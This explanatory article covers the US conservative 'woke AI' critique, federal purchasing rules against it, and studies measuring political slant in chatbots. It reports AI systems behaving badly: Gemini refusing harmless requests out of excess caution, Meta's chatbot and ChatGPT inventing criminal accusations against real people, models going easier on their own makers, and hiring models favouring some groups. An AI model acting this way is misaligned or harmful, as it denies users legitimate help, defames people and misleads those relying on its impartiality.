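# The US conservative case against "woke AI" and the dispute over which AI harms count

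## What conservatives charge and who makes the charge

Critics use the label "woke AI" for AI systems that they believe put progressive ideas about race, sex or gender ahead of accuracy. US conservatives and a number of technology investors have made this charge since 2023, and the Trump administration has written parts of it into federal policy since January 2025. The label reflects a dispute about which AI harms deserve attention. Many researchers, civil rights groups and Democratic officials worry about automated systems that treat people worse because of their race or sex, or that spread falsehoods. The conservative critics worry more about the people who work on those problems and the power this work gives them over what everyone else can read.

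People decide what a good answer is at every stage of building a chatbot. Developers first train its underlying large language model (LLM) on large amounts of text to answer prompts in ordinary language. They then reward some kinds of answer over others, and they usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user types anything.

A bias assessment tests whether a model's behaviour varies with social identity. According to Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, researchers usually define bias as something countable in the outputs, count it, and then try to reduce the count. BBQ, one of the tests they cite, consists of questions about people from different groups, posed first with too little information to answer and then with enough. Suppose a text mentions a grandfather and a grandson, and the question is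 which of them was uncomfortable using a phone. If nothing in the text settles it, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. Other assessments examine decisions instead of sentences, for example whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men. The usual name for that harm is algorithmic discrimination, which means worse treatment or outcomes for a protected group, caused by an automated system. Some laws cover it through disparate impact, a test of whether a rule has unequal effects on such groups, whatever its intent.

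Misinformation assessments work similarly. Evaluators ask questions that many people get wrong and count how often the model repeats the common false answer, or they ask for a fake news story and record whether the model writes one. Someone has to decide which claims count as false, and much of the political dispute begins with that decision.

Trust and safety teams decide which content or uses a platform or AI product restricts. Hardly anyone objects when they remove child abuse images or fraud, but restricting hate speech and disputed health claims is more controversial. On a social network, these teams act on posts that users wrote. At an AI company, they mostly restrict what the company's own product will produce. This difference matters a good deal when people call the restrictions censorship.

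President Biden made discrimination a federal AI concern with Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Much of the order dealt with security, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report safety tests. In a section on equity and civil rights, Biden told the Justice Department to coordinate civil rights enforcement on algorithmic discrimination and other agencies to issue guidance on AI in hiring, tenant screening and public benefits. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but does not define "ideological bias." Trump's order used "bias" to mean a slant in ideas, whereas Biden's had used it mainly for unequal treatment of people.

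### Three claims under one label

Critics of woke AI usually make three claims together, and each needs different evidence.

The slant claim is that models' answers favour the left. Researchers can at least partly test it by measuring political slant, the tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side on a stated test.

The censorship claim is that restricting a model's outputs suppresses speech. It turns on who did the restricting, and under what pressure.

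The conservative claim about categories is that calling something "bias" or "misinformation" is a political judgment presented as a technical one. No benchmark can settle this claim, because it concerns how people choose what a benchmark should measure.

Any of the three charges can be true without the others. A model might lean left because of the text it learned from, without any censorship. A company might suppress a lot of content, but from left and right equally. A bias metric might rest on a contestable value even if the model has no partisan lean.

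Dunivin and colleagues also make the category claim, writing that there is "no neutral default", though they want models to pay more attention to group identity and structural disadvantage, which is roughly the opposite of what conservatives want. They complain that bias mitigation pushes models toward a bland individualism. In their interviews with chatbots, versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 at first resisted attending to social identity and stressed treating each person as a unique individual. This is hard to reconcile with the view that bias work produces identity politics. Since people with opposing aims accept the category claim, little follows from it alone. A measure can also depend on a choice of categories and still describe something real, as the unemployment rate does when it depends on whom we count as looking for work.

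Most of the conservative case has reached the public through essays, podcasts, speeches and official letters. These are excellent evidence of what these conservatives believe and want done. Even when they come from senior figures, they cannot show that a model is slanted or that anyone suppressed lawful speech. Evidence for those claims could come from tests, internal documents or sworn testimony.

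### Andreessen's route from social media to AI

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), set out an early and unusually full version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay the firm published in June 2023. He goes through the common fears about AI one by one, including the fear that its harmful outputs will ruin society. People with this fear speak of "alignment" with human values, and Andreessen asks whose values those are. He presents "alignment" as a newer name that took hold among people worried about societal harms. That history is wrong, since researchers who feared losing control of AI had used the word for years, but his question doesn't depend on it.

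He answers it by analogy. Governments and activists, he writes, spent years pressing social media companies to suppress a widening range of content, and the same concerns are now moving to AI. Misinformation carries over unchanged, while hate speech becomes "algorithmic bias", which he calls its "mathematical counterpart". Linking hate speech to algorithmic bias is the weakest step in the argument, because much of the research on algorithmic bias concerns hiring, lending, policing and face recognition, where nobody's speech is at stake. The analogy fits much better where a chatbot declines to discuss something.

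Andreessen then concedes that there is no absolutist free speech position. Every country outlaws some content, and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence, so any platform will have some restrictions. But he says the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once a company has a framework for restricting even the worst material (his examples are one hurtful word and the false report that the Pope is dead), government agencies, pressure groups and other organisations will demand more restrictions. He argues that the people who run such frameworks come from a narrow slice of the American coastal elite, so the restrictions will widen to fit that group's morality. Because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", he thinks this fight matters far more than the one over social media.

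His prediction about institutions is plausible in outline, since rules do attract people who want more rules. But Fortune (2023) noted that he cited no specific example of AI censorship going too far. His own precedent now also counts against him. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, which shows that moderation can become less strict. A defender could reply that this happened only after Trump had won the election. That is a fair point, but it replaces "inevitability" with the weaker thesis that moderation follows political power.

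Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) extended the criticism of moderators to a much larger group of opponents, though it added no new argument about moderation. Under the heading "The Enemy", it listed "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", alongside sustainability and existential risk, as names for a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. It also named speech control and thought control as enemies, and said that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) responded by citing the then-ongoing fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example of what happens when people ignore risk management and ethics for the sake of growth.

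At that stage Andreessen described techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one, with adherents on the left and the right. By December 2024 his charge was blunter. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative media monitor, quoted him saying that large groups of people inside AI companies set policies, "write them down, and encode them into these systems". This description of how the companies work is largely right, and some of them publish their rules. The dispute is over whether those rules amount to censorship.

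### Sacks, Vance and the administration's version

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, brought the argument into government. Trump chose him in December 2024 as White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and Fortune (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent Silicon Valley supporters and fundraisers. He gave his fullest statement of the argument in a podcast interview with Andreessen and colleagues, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026) has a machine-made transcript, and its central lines match the quotations in The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*.

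Sacks starts from legal liability, whereas Andreessen starts from social media. He reads state measures on algorithmic discrimination in Colorado, Illinois and California as making developers liable when a model's output has a disparate impact on a protected group. He says discrimination is already illegal, so the authorities can pursue the business that made the decision rather than the tool's developer. In his account, developers cannot foresee every use and may be liable even for accurate output. He believes they can try to comply only by building in a "DEI layer" that anticipates unequal effects and then withholds or distorts the answer. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and refers to policies on the treatment and representation of social groups.) He thinks this leads to what he prefers to call "Orwellian AI", a system that "rewrites history in real time" to suit the people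 in power. He considers this the biggest risk of AI, well ahead of runaway machines, and expects the trust and safety apparatus of social media to move over to AI.

The incentive Sacks describes is worth taking seriously, because a developer who faces open-ended liability for unequal effects has a reason to avoid whole subjects, including true statements about them. His account of the history is weaker. He says Biden's order had about 20 pages of DEI language, but the whole order fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, and the section on equity and civil rights takes up only a few. He also treats the "Black George Washington" pictures from Google's Gemini image generator as a result of the same developments, but Biden's order gave developers no instruction on how to depict people, and Sacks offers no evidence that Google acted because of it.

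Sacks was AI czar when Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. He wrote on X that when colleagues asked how to define "woke", he told them to call Christopher Rufo, a conservative campaigner against DEI. According to Reuters, Sacks gave up the czar's post in March 2026, when his time as a special government employee ended. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and The Daily Signal lists Andreessen among the council's members. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new czar in October 2026 (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

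Vice President JD Vance made the argument to a diplomatic audience at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and that nobody would turn it into a tool for authoritarian censorship. He also brought up the George Washington images. In a distinction close to Andreessen's concession, he said that protecting a child from a predator online is quite different from keeping an adult from an opinion that a government considers misinformation. Some of his listeners were European, and his criticism was aimed partly at the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to manage risks from illegal and harmful content.

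Both investors have a financial stake in the outcome. Andreessen's firm funds AI companies. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, but Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) still describes Sacks as having extensive AI and crypto investments. Their critics often have political stakes. Revolving Door Project, for example, is a progressive watchdog that campaigns against the administration.

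### Whose censorship?

In American law, the censorship claim depends heavily on who is acting, because the First Amendment restrains the government. A company that decides what its chatbot will not write is making an editorial choice about its own product, much as a newspaper does when it turns down an article. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority treated a platform's curation of other people's posts as expression that the Constitution protects. But the Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing views on the government's behalf.

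Both sides cite *Murthy v. Missouri*, often for more than it decided. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials, saying that the White House, health agencies and security agencies had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. A district court ordered many of the officials to stop, and an appeals court upheld part of that order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the concrete personal stake that a lawsuit requires. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgment, so the plaintiffs could not show that particular officials had caused particular restrictions or were likely to cause more. The majority did not rule on whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters,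 thought that one plaintiff had standing and that the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

*Murthy* did not settle whether the Biden administration acted unlawfully, but it showed that plaintiffs must tie a specific restriction by a specific company to a specific official. The majority also rejected the idea that people can sue simply because they wanted to hear what someone else was prevented from saying. That could make it harder for chatbot users to sue over a refusal, since such a user looks more like a listener than a silenced speaker.

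In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded that 16 technology companies hand over their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content in AI systems. The companies included OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Elon Musk's xAI. The suspicion that officials had pressed AI companies to suppress content had some basis in what happened on social media. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told the committee in August 2024 that senior Biden officials repeatedly pressed the company to censor some COVID-19 posts, though he added that the decisions to remove them were Meta's own. There is less public evidence of such pressure over AI. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary pledges from seven AI companies, including one to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias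 and discrimination, which is far short of an order to suppress content. Companies that expect regulation may still not feel free to refuse such requests, so demanding the documents is a reasonable way to find out what happened, although the demand is not itself evidence of what they contain.

Many conservatives mean something broader than a First Amendment violation. They worry that a few firms can quietly decide what hundreds of millions of people learn. The best technical support for that worry comes from alignment researchers. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods for making models safe can be used for any purpose. The technique that stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never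 learns the material, but this is expensive. Retraining the finished model on chosen preferences or written principles is less expensive but also less thorough. Changing the system prompt and adding output filters is quick and cheap, but superficial.

Their evidence that this already happens comes mostly from China. China's internet regulator reportedly has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Their leading example of a private owner doing this is Musk, whose company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok to suit his views. They cite the Trump administration's push to remove DEI instructions from models as an example of pressure inside a democracy. The paper therefore supports Andreessen and Sacks on the mechanism but not on who is to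 blame, since none of these cases involves a progressive trust and safety team.

Ball and Hackemann think the Constitution would probably stop a US government from imposing censorship on models but might protect a private company that manipulates its own models. They oppose a halt to alignment research, which they consider necessary to prevent serious harm. Instead, they ask for outside audits, better tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that users can go elsewhere. Sacks also wants users to have alternatives, and in the interview he called open-source AI, which people can run on their own hardware, "synonymous with freedom".

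## Whether AI models lean left: incidents, tests and surveys

In Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order against "woke AI", Trump cited three incidents. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Another had declined to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other groups. A third had told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not name any company, but all three incidents match what users of Google's Gemini chatbot reported in February 2024.

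### Gemini, Starbuck and Grok

Google explained the pictures within days. Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, so it had tuned it to show people of various ethnicities when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog. But Google had not made exceptions for requests where a range of people makes no sense, such as a picture of a particular historical group. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google paused all images of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further in a memo to staff, writing that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable" (quoted in 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini's 'unacceptable' errors and 'at scale' fixes*).

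The conservative reading is right on an important point, which is that Google built a diversity goal into a product and the goal overrode accuracy. Google's account is self-interested, but its claim that nobody intended the result is easy to believe, given how much the result embarrassed the company. Raghavan also noted that Google had built the image feature on a model called Imagen 2. The feature's pictures are weak evidence of how Gemini answers a question on taxes.

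Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate DEI programmes, complained that Meta's chatbot made false claims about him. A Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign posted a screenshot of such claims in August 2024. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reported that the chatbot told users he had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, had denied the Holocaust and had pleaded guilty to a crime. Starbuck says he alerted Meta, which left the claims up for months and then only removed his name from written answers. He sued in April 2025 for more than $5 million, and a Meta executive apologised publicly. Under the settlement, described in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, he became a consultant to Meta on political bias and invented facts.

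The falsehoods were serious, but they are weak evidence of political bias. Chatbots also falsely accuse people of crimes when those people have no part in American politics. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose it. To show bias, someone would have to compare how often a model defames conservatives and similar liberals. Starbuck has since sued Google as well, and a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). A judge at that stage generally takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish them. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately engineered bias against him, but Claims Journal (2026) reports that he got this from the chatbot itself, a questionable source given his complaint that chatbots make things up.

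Elon Musk openly set out to remove "woke" answers from Grok. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had changed the system prompt to tell Grok to assume that some media information is biased. Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The same month it called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a user had asked for Grok's surname and the model had found a viral meme on the web. Grok 4 had also been looking up Musk's posts when users asked what it thought about a controversy. xAI told it to rely on "independent analysis" instead.

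The New York Times measured the effect of these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

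Incidents like these show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because people post screenshots of outrageous answers and rarely post dull ones. A product with hundreds of millions of users will produce plenty of outrageous answers even if it fails only once in a million. Incidents also don't show which way models lean overall, and the most notorious ones include black Founding Fathers and MechaHitler, which point in opposite directions. Measuring overall lean requires putting a fixed set of questions to many models and scoring the answers by a stated rule.

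### Questionnaires

Most early researchers used questionnaires written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which uses how far people agree with a list of statements to place them on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre on most of the tests.

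Röttger and colleagues objected, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), that researchers usually forced the model to choose one of the test's printed options. When they let models answer freely, the answers changed. The answers also changed with the wording used to force a choice and with small paraphrases of the statements. Results that vary this much with the test's format are weak evidence of a model's political leaning. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes.

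*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) confirmed earlier findings of a left lean and unstable scores. It applied the Political Compass Test in 14 languages to eight small open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 combinations of framing, instructions, answer format and other factors. Averaged over all these conditions, most models leaned left and libertarian. But the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format each moved the scores considerably, so a single reported position partly reflects the tester's choices.

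*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt questionnaires. It compares models' answers to Smartvote, a popular Swiss political questionnaire, with how they would vote in Swiss referenda on actual laws. On Smartvote, models agreed less with a party the further right it stood (a mean correlation of −0.77, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline). On the referenda, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks more like a bias against change than a preference for either side. Swiss referenda may be a poor guide to American arguments about guns or abortion, but the finding makes it hard to infer a left-wing answer on a particular bill from a left-wing score on general principles.

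### What readers perceive

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford instead asked Americans to rate models' answers for slant. They had 24 models answer questions on 30 political topics, then showed people pairs of answers without the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Raters saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that raters thought nearly every model's answer leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions.

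Democrats' perception of a left-leaning slant is probably the strongest evidence for the conservative complaint, because they have no obvious reason to invent a bias in their own favour. This is evidence about perception, and people can perceive slant in an accurate sentence, but that objection is weaker here because most of the questions were about values that facts can't settle. The researchers also found that a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, which suggests that companies have a simple remedy.

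The Washington Post reused the same questions on newer models in June 2026. The newspaper asked six models for answers of at most 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 7% and gave both sides in the other 93%. OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test didn't resemble how most people use its products.

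The post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* reports a rerun of the experiment on two of the models, with the Post's conditions removed step by step. The share of left-only answers fell at each step:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
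| As above, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The "fringe" questions were those where fewer than 30% of Democrats held the supposedly left-wing view or fewer than 30% of Republicans held the supposedly right-wing one. One of them asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Few Republicans favour that, so a model's answering no is little evidence that it leans left. The 30-word limit mattered because it leaves little room for a second opinion. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title may also have had an influence, perhaps because an essay usually argues for one side, but that effect was within the margin of error.

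The rerun's author is openly hostile to Trump, but some of the results were unfavourable to the models. Under a stricter rule, which also counted answers that gave both sides and then preferred one, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least somewhat, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's leaning answers leaned only moderately, and only 10.5% of its answers took a solidly left-wing position overall. The criticism of the questions also applies to the 2025 user study, which used the same questions, including the odd remark about an essay, but allowed longer answers.

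### Role-play and news

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses 20 role-play scenarios to try to get past the evasive answers that models often give to direct political questions. Each scenario has four stages of rising pressure. In one, the model's city declares itself a sanctuary for immigrants, a friend approves, and the model has to describe its thoughts and feelings. Three AI judges, versions of Grok, GPT and Claude, scored the replies for traits such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), seven of the eight models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

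However, the scores should be measured from +15.5 rather than zero, because that is what a deliberately balanced reply scored when Khetan and Khetan gave it to the judges as a check. From that baseline, Claude's 25 is a mild lean left and Llama's 39 is still a clear one, while Grok moves further to the right. The scores also depend on the choice of traits. A reply that stresses collective responsibility counts as left-wing on this scale, although plenty of churchgoing conservatives would give it.

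*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models report the news. Journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals helped write rules for a neutral answer, and AI judges applied them to four models' answers to 3,135 prompts in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on neutrality 83% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 82%, GPT-5.5 75% and Grok 4.3 70%. Only a minority of answers failed, and among the failures with a clear direction, GPT-5.5 leaned left 15.5 times as often as right, Claude 12.7 times and Gemini 4.9 times, while Grok leaned right 4.2 times as often as left. The rules for judging direction are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them in full.

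Grok 4.3 leaned right in NewsBench in May and left in the Post's test in June. The two tests differed in nearly every way. NewsBench used news prompts and allowed web searches, while the Post asked for 30 words on a policy question. I would therefore not trust any single number as a measure of a model's politics. Results for the other leading models are more consistent. They lean left in every test here that measures direction on American questions, though the lean ranges from slight to severe. These figures describe models available by mid-2026, and later releases may behave differently.

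### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased five ways, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally liberal prompts made models less objective than emotionally conservative ones did, which gives slight support to the conservative case.

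OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, code and homework, so the figure is almost no help in judging how it answers questions about politics.

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Republican health policy and one for an essay defending the Democrats', and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether a model helped equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A model could score very well on this test and still favour the left whenever someone asks for its own view.

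Both companies used their own models as graders, which could bias the results. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, more often than human raters agreed with each other (85%). But Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions on even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Outside testing can also catch biases that a company has little reason to look for. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models discuss 206 unflattering news stories about AI companies, and found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers. They found no evidence of this in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

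### Where the slant comes from

Some of the left lean comes from training data. Rozado compared models' writing with speeches in Congress and found that every public chatbot he analysed sounded more like Democrats than Republicans. Base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained as assistants, leaned the same way more mildly. In April 2025, Meta also wrote that leading models had historically leaned left because of the kinds of text available on the internet.

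The gap between base models and finished chatbots suggests that later training, in which companies pay people to score answers and train the model to produce the kind that scores well, adds to the lean. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* offers a plausible mechanism but does not test it. Companies work hard to stop models producing racist abuse, which often appears online beside ordinary conservative opinion. A model trained to avoid the abuse may also come to avoid the opinion. If so, safety work would cause part of the slant by accident, which is close to what conservatives allege, except that they consider it intentional.

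Another cause is deliberate instruction, as with Gemini's pictures and Grok's system prompts. The Decoder noted that in the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Musk's own. This is the cause that fits Marc Andreessen's charge that people write policies and encode them into models. But instruction can't be the only cause, since Grok and Arya still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones when their owners wanted the reverse.

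### Truth against neutrality

Training a model to be truthful may itself move it leftward. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), by Fulay and colleagues, examines reward models, the scoring systems that developers use to train chatbots. The researchers trained some of these only to score true statements above false ones, then had them score political statements. They tended to score the left-leaning statements higher.

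The study doesn't show that the left is simply right, because many of the political statements expressed values, such as support for equal rights for gay and transgender people, which fact-checkers can't mark true or false. The datasets of "truths" may have been slanted in their topics or style, or the accurate statement on some subjects, such as climate change, may be one that American liberals are currently more willing to make. The study can't fully separate these explanations.

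If a rule demands both truth and neutrality, a model can comply on questions of values by setting out each side fairly, but it can't comply on a question of fact where one party is mistaken if neutrality means taking a position halfway between the parties. NewsBench also shows that an accurate model isn't necessarily neutral. GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy of the four models, with no false claim in 91% of its answers, but its neutrality failures were the most lopsided.

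Many scholars go further and say that complete neutrality is impossible. The middle position is still a position, and where the middle lies depends on the country and the decade. Someone also has to decide which questions have two respectable sides. Because Gemini always gave both sides, it was the only one of the Post's six models to offer an argument for wars of conquest. A developer has to make a political judgment, though an easy one, to prevent that kind of answer.

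In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible, but Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that models can still be more or less neutral. A model can present several reasonable views, disclose its leanings, or decline to answer, and users can choose among models with different leanings. Each approach has drawbacks. The most obvious is that declining leaves the user without an answer. Fisher also co-wrote NewsBench, which judges a model's response by a standard that depends on the request. A model should write a one-sided speech when explicitly asked, correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and give a balanced answer to a question about values. Trained experts who applied these rules separately agreed fairly well (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

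### A hiring test that either side can cite

Researchers test models for hiring discrimination by giving them the same CV under different names, some more common among black or white Americans, or among men or women, and comparing how often they recommend an interview. Since only the name changes, a consistent gap is hard to explain by anything else.

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested models that rank CVs against job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%, much as civil rights groups had feared. Karvonen and Marks tested chatbot models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Basic instructions against bias seemed to work in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as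 a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of applicants, the models consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates.

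## Federal purchasing rules against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319), which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, limits which large language models federal agencies may buy. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" that companies sell in the private market, but that it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

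The order treats DEI as the main such ideology, and Trump gave no example of a right-wing dogma. The order defines DEI unusually broadly. In AI, the term covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in outputs, discriminating by race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Few people would want a government tool that distorts facts or discriminates, and the ban on discrimination would apply equally to hiring models that favour black candidates and those that favour white candidates. The list of concepts is harder to defend, because psychologists test claims about unconscious bias and argue over the results, and a model can't explain that argument without using the concept.

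Agencies may buy only LLMs that meet two conditions, called the Unbiased AI Principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

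That exception lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's ideological judgments. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, to let vendors do this by sharing a system prompt, specifications or test results. Where practicable, agencies should not demand model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Read literally, the exception could let a company sell an agency a model with a declared slant, but the same principle also requires a neutral tool. The order doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

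If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for taking the model out of service. Trump also told OMB to make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems.

### What agencies ask vendors for

OMB issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the 120-day deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), a memo by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), repeats both principles almost word for word. But its sentence on neutrality ends at "ideological dogmas", without "such as DEI", and DEI appears nowhere else in the memo. The omission doesn't change the order, but it leaves a contracting officer working from the memo with a general rule about ideology and no list of suspect concepts.

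Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency whose planned use calls for more information can request, for example, system prompts, a description of what the content filters block, or the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. That includes the rules of the European Union, which Vance had criticised, and those of Colorado.

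Vought left agencies some room for judgment. He noted that a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents raises more questions about truth than about neutrality, while a chatbot that serves the public may need extra documents. The requirements don't cover national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply them there. They also don't cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administrative work. For models under a free open-source licence, agencies need only check how well the model fits the principles before using it.

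Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending them at the latest. The memo expires two years after its date unless OMB decides otherwise, while the order has no expiry date.

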